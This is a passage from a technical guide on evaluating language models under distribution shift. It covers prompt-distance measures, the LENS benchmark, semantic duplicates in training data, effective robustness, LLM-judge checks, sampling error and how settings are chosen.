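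| 72 by place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.019 | 0.16 | 88 / 1 / 9 |
| 72 random pairs | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.57 | Not tested |

A larger shift raises perplexity and lowers the other three measures. The user groups shifted least by all four measures, but the models lost about twice as often on them as on the time splits.

### Distance between the prompts

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed their measure to compare machine-written text with human text, but it works on any two collections. The calculation has five steps:

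1. A language model converts each prompt into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors from both collections into $k$ clusters.
3. Counting the share of each collection in each cluster gives two histograms, $P$ for the training prompts and $Q$ for the test prompts.
4. The histograms are far apart if each differs a lot from a mixture of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(P|R_\lambda) = \sum_j P(j) \log \frac{P(j)}{R_\lambda(j)}$, and likewise for $Q$.
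5. Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 traces a curve through the points $\big(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q|R_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P|R_\lambda)}\big)$. MAUVE is the area under it.

The mixture is needed because the divergence between $P$ and $Q$ themselves is infinite whenever a cluster contains prompts from only one collection. Identical histograms score 1, and the score approaches 0 as the overlap disappears.

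The constant $c$ strongly affects the result. Suppose 80% of a software firm's training questions are about billing and 20% about faults, while its test questions are split evenly, and the clusters match these two topics. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the mixture is 65% billing, and the two divergences are 0.047 and 0.054. With $c = 1$ the point on the curve is (0.95, 0.95), but with $c = 5$ it is (0.79, 0.76). MAUVE values from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same settings.

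A low MAUVE score doesn't always mean the test prompts are unfamiliar. If the training questions are half about billing and half about faults, and the test questions are all about billing, MAUVE falls well below 1 even though the model trained on plenty of billing questions. MAUVE can also miss a real shift. If the clusters follow topic, a change from polite to rude customers may not change the histograms.

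The Δ-score comes from Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, where it has the name $Q$. It starts from the "depth" of a prompt, which is high if the prompt lies near the centre of the training data:

$$D(x) = 2 - \text{average cosine distance from } x \text{ to the training prompts}$$

$$\Delta = \Pr\big[D(X) \le D(Y)\big]$$

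Here $X$ is a random training prompt and $Y$ a random test prompt. A value of 0.5 means test prompts are as central as training prompts, and a lower value means they tend to lie further out. In the paper that introduced the measure, comparing a collection of human-written sentences with a synthetic counterpart gave 0.41. Estimates from samples of 500 texts had a standard deviation of only about 0.009.

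Depth reduces each prompt to one number, its distance from the centre, and discards the direction. In the example with an all-billing test set, billing questions are on average as far from the training data as fault questions if both topics are equally varied. The Δ-score is then 0.5, as if nothing had changed. A test set of unusually typical prompts scores above 0.5, so averaging over many splits can hide shifts because scores above and below 0.5 cancel out.

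Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. LENS measures the perplexity of the test prompts under a model fine-tuned on the training prompts. (Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so the figures in the table must have been rescaled.) The model's pretraining limits what this measure can detect, because a pretrained model predicts most ordinary English well whichever prompts it was fine-tuned on. Repetitive prompts are also easy to predict, which may be why the user-group splits have a slightly lower perplexity than random pairs.

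N-gram overlap is the share of short word sequences in one collection that also occur in the other. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, combines this share for sequences of one to four words. Both compare only wording, so they show no overlap between "My invoice is wrong" and "You overcharged me", and a large overlap between two unrelated requests that use the same template.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline from random pairs. Two random samples of WildChat prompts score 0.57 on BLEU, so the user groups' 0.49 is a modest change. Without the baseline, a reader could take 0.49 to mean that half the wording was new. Random pairs score 0.96 on MAUVE instead of 1 because two samples of 1,000 prompts differ by chance. The baseline has to use the same sample size, clustering and vector model as the comparison itself. The model affects the Δ-score a great deal. On the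 same time splits, the score averaged 0.50 with Llama's vectors, which suggests no shift, and 0.40 with those of the larger Qwen model.

#### Finding out what the distance consists of

The distance between the training and test sets can't show which property changed, so the tester also has to compare the two sets on everything that should have stayed the same, such as length, language and the share of requests for code. Seegmiller and Preum compared by eye 30 pairs of prompts from each kind of split. They noticed that later prompts were longer and gave more instructions about format. They had picked the most typical training prompts and the least typical test prompts, which brings out differences but doesn't show how common those differences are.

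Their examples suggest that the splits by place may differ in language as well as geography. One of the prompts from Paris is in French, though the data should all be in English. A few such prompts would hardly matter, but if the language filter missed many from Paris and Moscow, part of the distance between places is a difference in language. Running another language detector on each place's prompts would show how many are not in English.

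A few heavy users may also account for much of the difference. Both published examples from Pennsylvania ask for a script about American college sport, and both from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story. Two people with fixed habits might write prompts so different that MAUVE is close to zero, but it would be strange if the English-speaking residents of two American states did.

Very heavy users are a known problem in WildChat. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used a later, larger version of the dataset and removed IP addresses that appeared to be shared or had more than 161 conversations. This excluded only 3,099 addresses (fewer than 0.2%) but 677,000 conversations (about a fifth). They then compared the remaining users with a random sample of Microsoft Bing Copilot users and found that they most resembled Copilot's most active users. A shift between groups of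 WildChat users may therefore be a poor guide to shifts among ordinary users. Capping the number of prompts per address would reduce the influence of the heaviest users.

### Duplicates in the training data

A test prompt can be far from the average training prompt and still have a duplicate in the training data. An exact duplicate repeats the prompt word for word. A near duplicate changes a few words, so a search for long shared word sequences usually finds it. That search usually misses a semantic duplicate, which poses the same problem in different words.

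The most thorough recent count of semantic duplicates comes from Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They used Olmo 3 because they needed a model with public training data. They searched all the data from its later training stages plus a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They converted training texts and test items into vectors and, for each item, took candidates from the 0.1% of training texts most similar to it. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test item.

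| Benchmark | Kind of item | Found in Olmo 3's training data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python tasks | Semantic duplicates of 100% of items |
| CodeForces | Competition programming problems | Semantic duplicates of 76% of items |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of items |
| MuSR | Reasoning problems set in stories | None |

The exact copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, and Olmo's developers have since removed them. They had already filtered for duplicates before training, but standard filters remove few semantic duplicates. Of those found for CodeForces, the best single filter removed 6.5%, and a combination of up to seven filters removed 10.9%. For MBPP, the combined filters removed 0.6%.

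The 100% for MBPP partly reflects how ordinary its tasks are. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any large collection of Python code probably contains. Spiesberger and colleagues also count a training example as a duplicate if it poses a more general problem that covers the test item. Whatever the reason for the overlap, MBPP can't show how a model handles unfamiliar programming tasks if the training data cover everything in MBPP.

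Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much semantic duplicates raise scores. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item, and reproduced this rate with MuSR, which had no natural duplicates. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 10,000 clean examples, and a second copy on the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR items. Accuracy on the other 125 items, which had no duplicates, was also 10 to 11 points higher in the second copy than in the first for Olmo 3 and two Qwen models.

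Deleting the duplicated items from a test set and scoring the rest therefore does not fully correct the scores, since the duplicates can raise scores on the remaining items too. The evidence for Olmo, though, is weaker than the average suggests. Scores did not differ after five passes through the data, and part of the gap after ten arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

Similarity in topic did not have the same effect. Fine-tuning Olmo on the training texts closest to MuSR that weren't duplicates hardly changed its accuracy. A tester can therefore keep training data on the same subject as the test, as long as it doesn't contain the same problems.

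#### Repeated templates in LENS

Seegmiller and Preum kept only unique prompts and excluded the test prompts from the oracle's training data. This rules out exact duplicates but not near-duplicates. In their manual comparison, they found the same template several times, a request to write a very short reply to a message, with a different message each time. If the oracle was trained on a template that also appears in the test, its lead shows the benefit of having seen that template.

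Even without templates, one person's prompts tend to resemble one another. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found that WildChat users settle into habitual phrasings as they gain experience, and had to filter out consecutive conversations that were too similar. Randomly splitting a user group's prompts puts prompts from the same person in both the oracle's training set and the test set. Assigning all prompts from each IP address to one set would prevent most of this overlap, though not for people on changing or shared connections.

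#### When the pretraining data are closed

A tester can search their own fine-tuning data in full, but for most models nobody outside the company can search the pretraining data. There are several partial substitutes:

- Write new items after the model's release, or use a benchmark that adds new ones regularly. A fresh item can't have an exact copy in older data, but it can have semantic duplicates.
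- Search an open collection such as Olmo's. A duplicate there makes one in a closed collection likely, because most developers use much of the same public web text. Finding none is weaker evidence, since closed collections can be far larger.
- Add a control benchmark on the same subject. If a model improves on the main benchmark but not on the control, it may have learned the benchmark and not the skill. The model has to score well above chance on the control. Spiesberger and colleagues' control for MuSR failed this requirement, because Olmo scored 28% where guessing gives about 24%.
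- Compare models that share the same pretrained weights. Earlier exposure to the test then affects both, as it does in LENS, where each model and its oracle start from the same Llama or Qwen.

Tests for memorisation check whether a model can recognise or complete an item's exact wording, so they are unlikely to catch semantic duplicates.

Removing duplicates can also change how hard a test is. In CodeForces, easier problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate, so a cleaned test set contains a larger share of hard problems. A lower score on the cleaned set could come from the loss of familiar items or from the added difficulty.

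### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

To estimate how much harder the OOD test set is, the tester can score a reference model on both sets. Its training should favour neither of them. Write $R_P$ and $R_Q$ for its scores on the ID and OOD test sets, and $S_P$ and $S_Q$ for those of the model under test, as before. Then

$$\text{excess drop} = (S_P - S_Q) - (R_P - R_Q)$$

If the firm's model scores 78% on questions that raise one problem and 60% on questions that raise several, it drops 18 points. If the reference model falls from 82% to 70%, it drops 12 points, so the firm's model has an excess drop of 6 points. The other 12 points are probably due to difficulty, but only if the reference model is equally familiar with both kinds of question. Using several reference models from different developers makes it less likely that one model's training skews the comparison.

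Human scores can also serve as a reference. If experienced support staff solve 95% of each set, the second set isn't much harder for them. However, some tasks that are easy for people are hard for models, and vice versa, so human scores are better for finding faulty or ambiguous items than for predicting how much a model's score will drop.

An oracle model gives more direct evidence because it answers the same prompts as the model under test and differs only in its training data. The full comparison requires training one model on each distribution and testing both models on both distributions. The accuracies below are invented.

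| | Test set A | Test set B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 80% | 60% |
| Trained on B | 70% | 68% |

The model trained on A scores 20 points lower on test set B than on test set A. Training on B instead recovers only 8 of those points. The remaining 12 are the gap between two models that were each tested on familiar data, so they reflect the difficulty of test set B. The table also shows that neither training set is simply better, since each model scores higher than the other on its own test set.

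#### What the LENS comparisons show

LENS has this two-way design for user groups and places, since every pair of groups and every pair of places appears in both directions. The 87% loss rate varied little between splits, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The model trained on a group's own prompts therefore won almost regardless of which group it was. Better training data in one group can't explain that, because the model trained on the better data would have won in both directions. Nor can the size of the training sets, since both models in a comparison had 10,000 examples for user groups and 5,000 for places. (The smaller sets do make it risky to compare places with user groups.)

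The oracle won 87% of comparisons and lost 2%. This advantage is surprisingly large, because both models in each comparison start from the same pretrained weights and train on answers from the same family of OpenAI models, and the groups' prompts overlap substantially. Near duplicates may explain part of it, especially for users who send many templated prompts. This explanation is less convincing for low-volume users, whose prompts Seegmiller and Preum describe as more varied.

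A random baseline for the loss rate would help, as it did for distance. Seegmiller and Preum measured MAUVE on 72 random pairs but did not report how often a model loses when its training data and the oracle's are two random samples of the same prompts. If the comparison is fair, the two models should win about equally often. A result far from that would point to a fault in the procedure, such as a preference for the answer in a particular position. Outsiders would have had to rebuild the splits to check, because in May 2026 the repository for the dataset code, *pkseeg/lens* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026), contained only a note that the code was still to come.

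The 44% for the time splits is hard to compare with the 87% because the oracles are trained differently. For user groups, all of the oracle's training data come from the test group. For time, the oracle trains on a sample of every month up to and including the test month. In one case, the paper compares a Qwen model trained on months 0 to 3 with an oracle trained on months 0 to 7, using prompts from month 7. Because the months are equal in size, about half of the oracle's data come from months 0 to 3, and only an eighth come from month 7. The model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of the comparisons and won 30%. An oracle trained only on month 7 might have won by more.

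This difference in design probably explains much of the mismatch between distance and loss. In the split by place, the model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California had the same MAUVE as the average time split, 0.54, but its oracle was purer and it lost 77% of its comparisons, 33 percentage points more. MAUVE measures how far the model's training prompts are from the test prompts, but the loss rate also depends on how close the oracle's training prompts are to them.

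Seegmiller and Preum report "large performance drops (73% average loss)" in their abstract. The 73% is the average share of comparisons that the models lost, and it doesn't measure how much worse their answers were. If a judge always notices a small flaw, a model can lose every comparison with answers that are nearly as good. Readers also need to compare the loss rate with the win rate, since two equally good models that never tie each lose 50% of comparisons. On the time splits, the models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, a difference of only 7 points. Because Seegmiller and Preum didn't report how the models scored on prompts like those in their training data, nobody can calculate a generalisation gap from these results.

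### Quality of the answers

A model's score can also fall because the answers used for scoring are worse in the OOD test set. Suppose a classifier that chooses between two labels is right 90% of the time on both sets, but 5% of the labels are wrong in the ID set and 15% in the OOD set. The classifier agrees with a wrong label whenever it makes a mistake of its own, so its measured accuracy is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 86\%$$

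on the ID set and

$$0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.15 = 78\%$$

on the OOD set. The 8-point gap comes entirely from the labels.

To detect this, several people label a sample from each set, and the tester compares how often they agree. Kirk and colleagues' reward model, for example, lost about as much accuracy between Reddit and news as people lost in agreement with one another. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is very common, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

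$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. When Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether a chatbot had completed the user's task, they agreed on 62% of the sample. Kappa was only 0.25, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 49%.

Some of that disagreement comes from real prompts themselves. Many of the conversations that Hicke and Tomlinson's automatic classifier marked as incomplete had no definite task, such as those where the user typed only "Hi". Training on tidy instructions and testing on real conversations therefore changes both the kind of prompt and how clearly the right answer is defined. Removing prompts without a clear task from both sets makes the comparison fairer, but the results then apply to less of what users type.

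The answers can also change because a different model wrote them. Zhao and colleagues report that 76% of the WildChat conversations used GPT-3.5 and 24% used GPT-4, but the proportions varied over time. They suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for lack of money, and from January 2024 most conversations used GPT-4. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers marked out of 10, they scored GPT-4 at 8.99 and GPT-3.5 at 7.94.

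Seegmiller and Preum describe the shift in LENS as covariate shift, but on the time axis both the prompts and the model that wrote the training answers change. In the later months, the oracle's training data probably contain more GPT-4 answers than its opponent's do, so some of the oracle's 7-point lead may come from learning from a better model. Training only on GPT-3.5's answers, or regenerating every answer with one model, would separate the two effects.

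The same change would distort a test that used WildChat's original answers as references. A model that wins half of its comparisons against GPT-3.5's answers to early prompts would win fewer against GPT-4's answers to later ones, even if the later prompts were no less familiar. Having the same person or model write the references for both sets avoids this, though a model writing them may still answer one set better than the other. To check for this, people could rate a sample of references from each set without knowing which set each came from.

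## Scoring answers and comparing drops in performance

Suppose model A scores 80% on the ID test set and 60% on the OOD test set, and model B scores 60% and 50%. Which model handles the shift better depends on the measure.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD score | 60% | 50% | A |
| Generalisation gap | 20 points | 10 points | B |
| Share of the ID score retained | 75% | 83% | B |
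| Share of the lead over guessing retained, if guessing gives 50% | 33% | 0% | A |

A is the better choice for unfamiliar prompts because it gets more of them right, even though B has the smaller gap and retains a larger share of its score. If every question has two possible answers, B has dropped to the level of guessing, and its gap is only 10 points because it started only 10 points above that level. On tests with a fixed number of options, it is safer to compute the share retained after subtracting the guessing score, $c$, from both scores: $(S_Q - c)/(S_P - c)$.

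A claim that one training method generalises better than another is about the drop, so the OOD score alone can't support it. But a gap of 20 points means little until the tester knows how far other models with an ID score of 80% fall on the same test. (Part of any drop may also be correct answers in a format that the scoring program can't read.)

### Comparing a drop with the expected drop

Effective robustness is a model's OOD score minus the score that other models' results would predict from its ID score. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced it in a study of 204 image classifiers. To find the expected score, they fitted a line to 78 ordinary models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The line is straight once the scores are converted to log-odds:

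$$\beta(S_P) = \text{expit}\big(w\,\text{logit}(S_P) + b\big), \qquad \rho = S_Q - \beta(S_P)$$

Here $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, expit is its inverse, $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line, and $\rho$ is the effective robustness.

For A and B, we assume a line with $w = 1$ and $b = -0.8$. A's ID score of 80% has a logit of 1.39. Subtracting 0.8 gives 0.59, which converts back to a predicted score of 64%, so A's actual 60% is 4 points below the prediction. The table also covers B and a second, flatter line.

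| Assumed line | A: expected OOD score | A: effective robustness | B: expected OOD score | B: effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 1$, $b = -0.8$ | 64% | −4 | 40% | +10 |
| $w = 0.3$, $b = -0.2$ | 55% | +5 | 48% | +2 |

B is ahead using the first line and A is ahead using the second, although their scores haven't changed. So the line has to be based on results from real models tested on the same two sets.

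A model can gain effective robustness even as its accuracy falls both in and out of distribution. Taori and colleagues tested some classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. On one test with video frames, these models scored 6.7 points above the line on average. But those built on one common network scored 8.5 points lower on average on the same frames than that network did without adversarial training. Their ID accuracy had fallen so far that their lower OOD accuracy was still above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for improvement over both the line and the original model.

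Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines across more than 3,000 trained models, nearly all of them for image tasks. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected by the same procedure as the original, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in OOD scores (on a scale much like log-odds). On another pair of datasets, longer training, more data from the same source and different model sizes moved models along the line but not above it. If the same holds for a language model, a developer who doubles the fine-tuning data and sees the OOD score rise has a better model, but its OOD score may be no higher than the line predicts from its ID score.

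#### When no line fits

The ID score sometimes predicts very little. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital missing from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on the new hospital's images, so an expected score based on a line fitted to these results would be almost meaningless.

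Fine-tuned language models can show a similar pattern because their ID scores are close together. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. After fine-tuning, larger models outperformed smaller ones by only 0.014 and 0.026 on the ID benchmark, but by 0.104 and 0.172 on experiments held out from training. When ID scores are this close, small errors in them would produce large errors in the predicted OOD scores.

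The relation may also bend. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that studies using BOSS found straight, piecewise and V-shaped relations, depending on the task, model size and length of training. The way a test set was built can cause a bend. ImageNet-A contains only images that one particular classifier got wrong, and Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than that classifier scored near chance on it, while among more accurate models, scores rose steeply with accuracy. BOSS could have the same problem, because its creators favoured datasets on which one model did badly.

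Noisy labels can also break the usual relation between a model's accuracy in and out of distribution. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), this happened with satellite images when the models fitted wrong training labels exactly, but not when the labels were clean or training stopped early. Preference data are noisy too, since people agree on the better of two summaries only about 70% of the time.

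Comparing models with different training data requires more than one ID test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and tested both on a newer version of CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 as the only ID test set, the ImageNet models scored 3.9 points above expectation on average. But they had not been trained on CIFAR-10, so they did relatively badly on it, which lowered their expected OOD score. When Shi and colleagues predicted the OOD score from accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the advantage shrank to 0.6 points. Likewise, comparing a summariser trained on Reddit posts with one trained on e-mails requires an ID test set for each.

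Few studies of instruction-tuned models include enough models to fit a line. Kirk and colleagues had three LLaMA models or methods per task. Shi and colleagues got a wide range of ID scores by training on random subsets of the data, which a tester could do with little compute using SFT. If SFT models trained on 1,000 to 100,000 examples form a line, the tester can check whether an RLHF model lies above it. Without a line, the tester can at least choose models with similar ID scores. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) criticises an earlier comparison of fine-tuned models on several OOD test sets because it did not control for ID performance or for the size and quality of the pretrained models.

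### What a head-to-head win rate adds

Two models with the same win rate against reference answers can still differ in quality. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, models A and B both beat the reference on 50 and both lose to it on 30, while only A beats it on 10 and only B beats it on the other 10. Both have a win rate of 60%. If a judge then compares their answers directly, and prefers A's on the 10 prompts where only A beat the reference and on 60 of the 80 where the models had the same result, A wins 70 to 30.

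Comparing the two models directly also removes the reference answers as a source of error, which is useful if they are better in one test set than in the other. However, the win rate doesn't measure how good either model is. If A's win rate against B is 60% on the ID set and 70% on the OOD set, A may have held steady while B got worse, or both may have got worse and B more so. The tester still needs to score each model against a fixed standard to tell these cases apart.

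The same change in win rate can also mean different things depending on the starting rate. A rise from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.2, while a rise from 90% to 95% multiplies them by about 2.1.

### Checking the judge on both test sets

A judge that is reliable on familiar material may be less reliable on the OOD test set. Kirk and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare summaries with the references for 25 inputs from each summary test set. Two people judged each comparison. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

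| Judge | SFT on Reddit | RLHF on Reddit | SFT on news | RLHF on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40 | 40 | 8 | 24 |
| People | 40 | 48 | 30 | 30 |

GPT-4 rated RLHF far above SFT on news, but people saw no difference between them. Between Reddit and news, SFT lost more points than RLHF in GPT-4's ratings (32 versus 16) but fewer in people's ratings (10 versus 18).

Kirk and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agreed well with people, partly because the two gave the same verdict on 69% to 74% of comparisons. But an agreement rate doesn't show whether one judge favors the model more than the other does. For the SFT model, agreement was 72% on both Reddit and news. On Reddit the disagreements cancelled out, so people and GPT-4 both gave the model a 40% win rate. On news, the win rates imply that in most disagreements people preferred the model's summary and GPT-4 preferred the reference.

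These results are based on very few summaries. GPT-4's 8% is two wins out of 25 and its 24% is six, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1% to 26% and 9% to 45%. The equal 30% scores from people are compatible with a true difference of 20 points in either direction. The 22-point disagreement between GPT-4 and people on SFT's news summaries is about two standard errors. On its own, that would be worth following up, but it is the largest of four such comparisons, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 judges news differently.

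GPT-4 did better in a larger check, which used comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. It picked the summary that people preferred in 71.7% of Reddit pairs and 65.5% of news pairs, about as often as people agree with one another. Those summaries came from older models, though, so the check doesn't rule out a bias against the summaries of one LLaMA model. For the instruction task, Kirk and colleagues relied on the earlier validation of AlpacaEval's judge and did no check of their own, so the judge was never checked on Sequential Instructions, the test set they used to support their main claim about larger shifts.

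Janiak and colleagues compared their Llama judge with people on a much larger sample of 1,920 answers. Agreement was 77.6% on factuality, 98.4% on safety and 84.8% on whether a refusal came with a helpful alternative. But they report agreement by criterion and not by test set, so it is unclear whether the judge did worse on the OOD prompts.

Fine-tuning a judge doesn't necessarily help, because the judge then has a training distribution of its own. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) concludes that a large model without fine-tuning is the better choice outside the judge's training domain. When the researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter judge, its ratings of conciseness and readability improved a little, but its ratings of factuality got worse.

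#### Length as a source of false differences

A judge may prefer the longer of two answers even when it is no better. Kirk and colleagues note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers. Janiak and colleagues suggest that win rates in earlier studies may partly reflect style or conciseness instead of accuracy.

A constant preference for length would affect both test sets equally and largely drop out of the gap. The trouble starts when the difference in length changes with the prompts. Take two equally good models and a judge that picks the longer answer 60% of the time. If the first model's answer is longer on 60% of ID prompts, it wins

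$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$$

of the comparisons. If its answer is longer on 90% of OOD prompts, it wins $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 58\%$ there. Its win rate has risen by 6 points through length alone.

To check for this, the tester can compute the win rate separately for pairs of similar length in each test set. Having people judge more than 25 prompts also helps. If a judge and a person disagree on 28% of the answers, as in the SFT check, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about 11 points with 25 prompts and under 4 points with 200.

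### How much of the difference could be chance

A generalisation gap combines the sampling errors of two scores, and a comparison of two gaps combines four. With 500 prompts per test set and success rates near one half, each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/500}$, or 2.2 points. If the four samples are independent, the difference between two models' gaps has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.25}{500}} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

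The difference would have to reach about 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Usually the models answer the same prompts, so the samples aren't independent, and the tester can use this to reduce the error. A hard prompt lowers both models' scores, and much of its effect disappears when the tester subtracts one model's result from the other's prompt by prompt. What remains depends on $d$, the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two models succeeds. When the models are about equally good, the standard error of the difference between their gaps is approximately $\sqrt{2d/500}$:

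| Share of prompts on which only one model succeeds | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 50% (independent results) | 4.5 points |
| 25% | 3.2 points |
| 10% | 2.0 points |

Pairing is also possible between the two test sets when each OOD prompt is a rewritten ID prompt, as in the tests of rewording.

The 3.5-point rise in head-to-head win rate that Kirk and colleagues reported between the ID test and AlpacaEval is within the range of chance. Janiak and colleagues list 1,033 prompts in the ID set and 805 in AlpacaEval. If Kirk and colleagues scored all of them, the change has a standard error of

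$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1033} + \frac{0.25}{805}} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

and a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 8 points. RLHF and best-of-16 both rose by about this much, but that isn't two independent confirmations, since both were compared with the same SFT model on the same prompts.

For Sequential Instructions, with 533 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two models' gaps is 3.8 points without pairing. RLHF's gap would need to be at least 7 or 8 points smaller than SFT's for an unpaired comparison to be convincing.

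These calculations account for the choice of prompts but not for randomness in training. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) cites an experiment in which copies of BERT differed only in their random seeds. The copies scored about the same on an ID test of whether one sentence follows from another, but their scores varied widely on an OOD test of the same skill. Testing on more prompts wouldn't have removed that variation. A claim about a training method therefore needs several training runs, which should include new reward models for RLHF and best-of-N. In their OPT experiments, Kirk and colleagues saw little variation between seeds for SFT and RLHF but more for reward models.

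### Choosing settings without the test set

Developers have to choose a learning rate, a stopping point and other settings before a model's final test. Choosing them by OOD score inflates that score and can make methods appear to differ when they don't.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed how large this effect can be. They built DomainBed, a program for comparing training methods under the same conditions, and ran nine methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and each model was trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. Eight of the methods were designed to improve on plain training, which minimises error on the training data, or to adapt it for new domains. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study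 three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

They chose among the 20 combinations in three ways. The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent, averaged over all seven datasets and then for Colored MNIST alone.

| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training, average | Best other method, average | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
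| Training domains left out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Data from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat plain training's average by more than one point, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. They don't claim that improvement is impossible, and plain training was a strong baseline here, with a larger network than most earlier studies used.

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain. IRM looks for features that predict the label in the same way across the training domains, so it should learn to ignore colour. It beat plain training by 11.7 points when the experimenters chose settings on the test domain, but not when they used held-back training data. IRM scored 70.2% with settings chosen on the test domain, and plain training scored 52.0% with settings chosen on held-back training data.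 Comparing these two scores would give IRM a lead of 18.2 points, which is 6.5 points more than when both methods use the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

Choosing a version of a model by its accuracy on familiar data can mean picking one that does badly on unfamiliar data. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that versions with high accuracy on held-back training data often did badly on the test domain. But the developer will face the same loss of performance in use, so the test score should include it.

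A developer can also set aside a second shifted dataset for tuning. The software firm could tune on questions about one product missing from training and test on questions about another. DomainBed's second row uses a similar method, which gave lower averages than tuning on held-back training data, although Colored MNIST accounts for most of the difference. The approach depends on the two shifts having something in common.

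Kirk and colleagues followed the rule of choosing models on ID data, but they selected SFT and RLHF models differently. They chose the SFT model by its loss on example answers and the RLHF model by its reward. Reward is probably closer to what GPT-4 later judged. For the LLaMA summarisers, they tried five learning rates for RLHF and three for SFT. The lowest SFT rate worked best, so an even lower one might have done better and reduced RLHF's lead.

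## Designing comparisons that separate training data from training method

When one company's chatbot handles unfamiliar prompts better than another's, the training method is only one possible reason. The companies also pretrained on different text, collected different prompts, used different example answers and preference data, and used different amounts of compute. The difference in out-of-distribution scores combines all of these effects, and retesting the finished models can't separate them.

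An instruction-tuned model and the pretrained model it came from (its base model) at least share their pretraining. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared eight such pairs on GSM8K and on MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations. They reasoned that if instruction tuning improves reasoning, its advantage should persist in the clinical setting. They gave each model 20 attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. Each cell below gives the base model's score, then the instruction-tuned model's, in per cent.

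| Model | GSM8K, no worked examples | GSM8K, eight worked examples | MedCalc, no worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters) | 86.5 / 84.8 | 83.3 / 85.8 | 42.7 / 30.4 |
| SmolLM (3 billion) | 86.5 / 72.0 | 93.3 / 90.1 | 61.9 / 39.3 |
| Llama 3 (3 billion) | 56.7 / 61.9 | 73.9 / 81.3 | 62.1 / 28.9 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 97.7 / 67.9 | 93.0 / 96.1 | 52.1 / 56.8 |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 97.7 / 67.0 | 96.2 / 97.4 | 70.1 / 60.2 |
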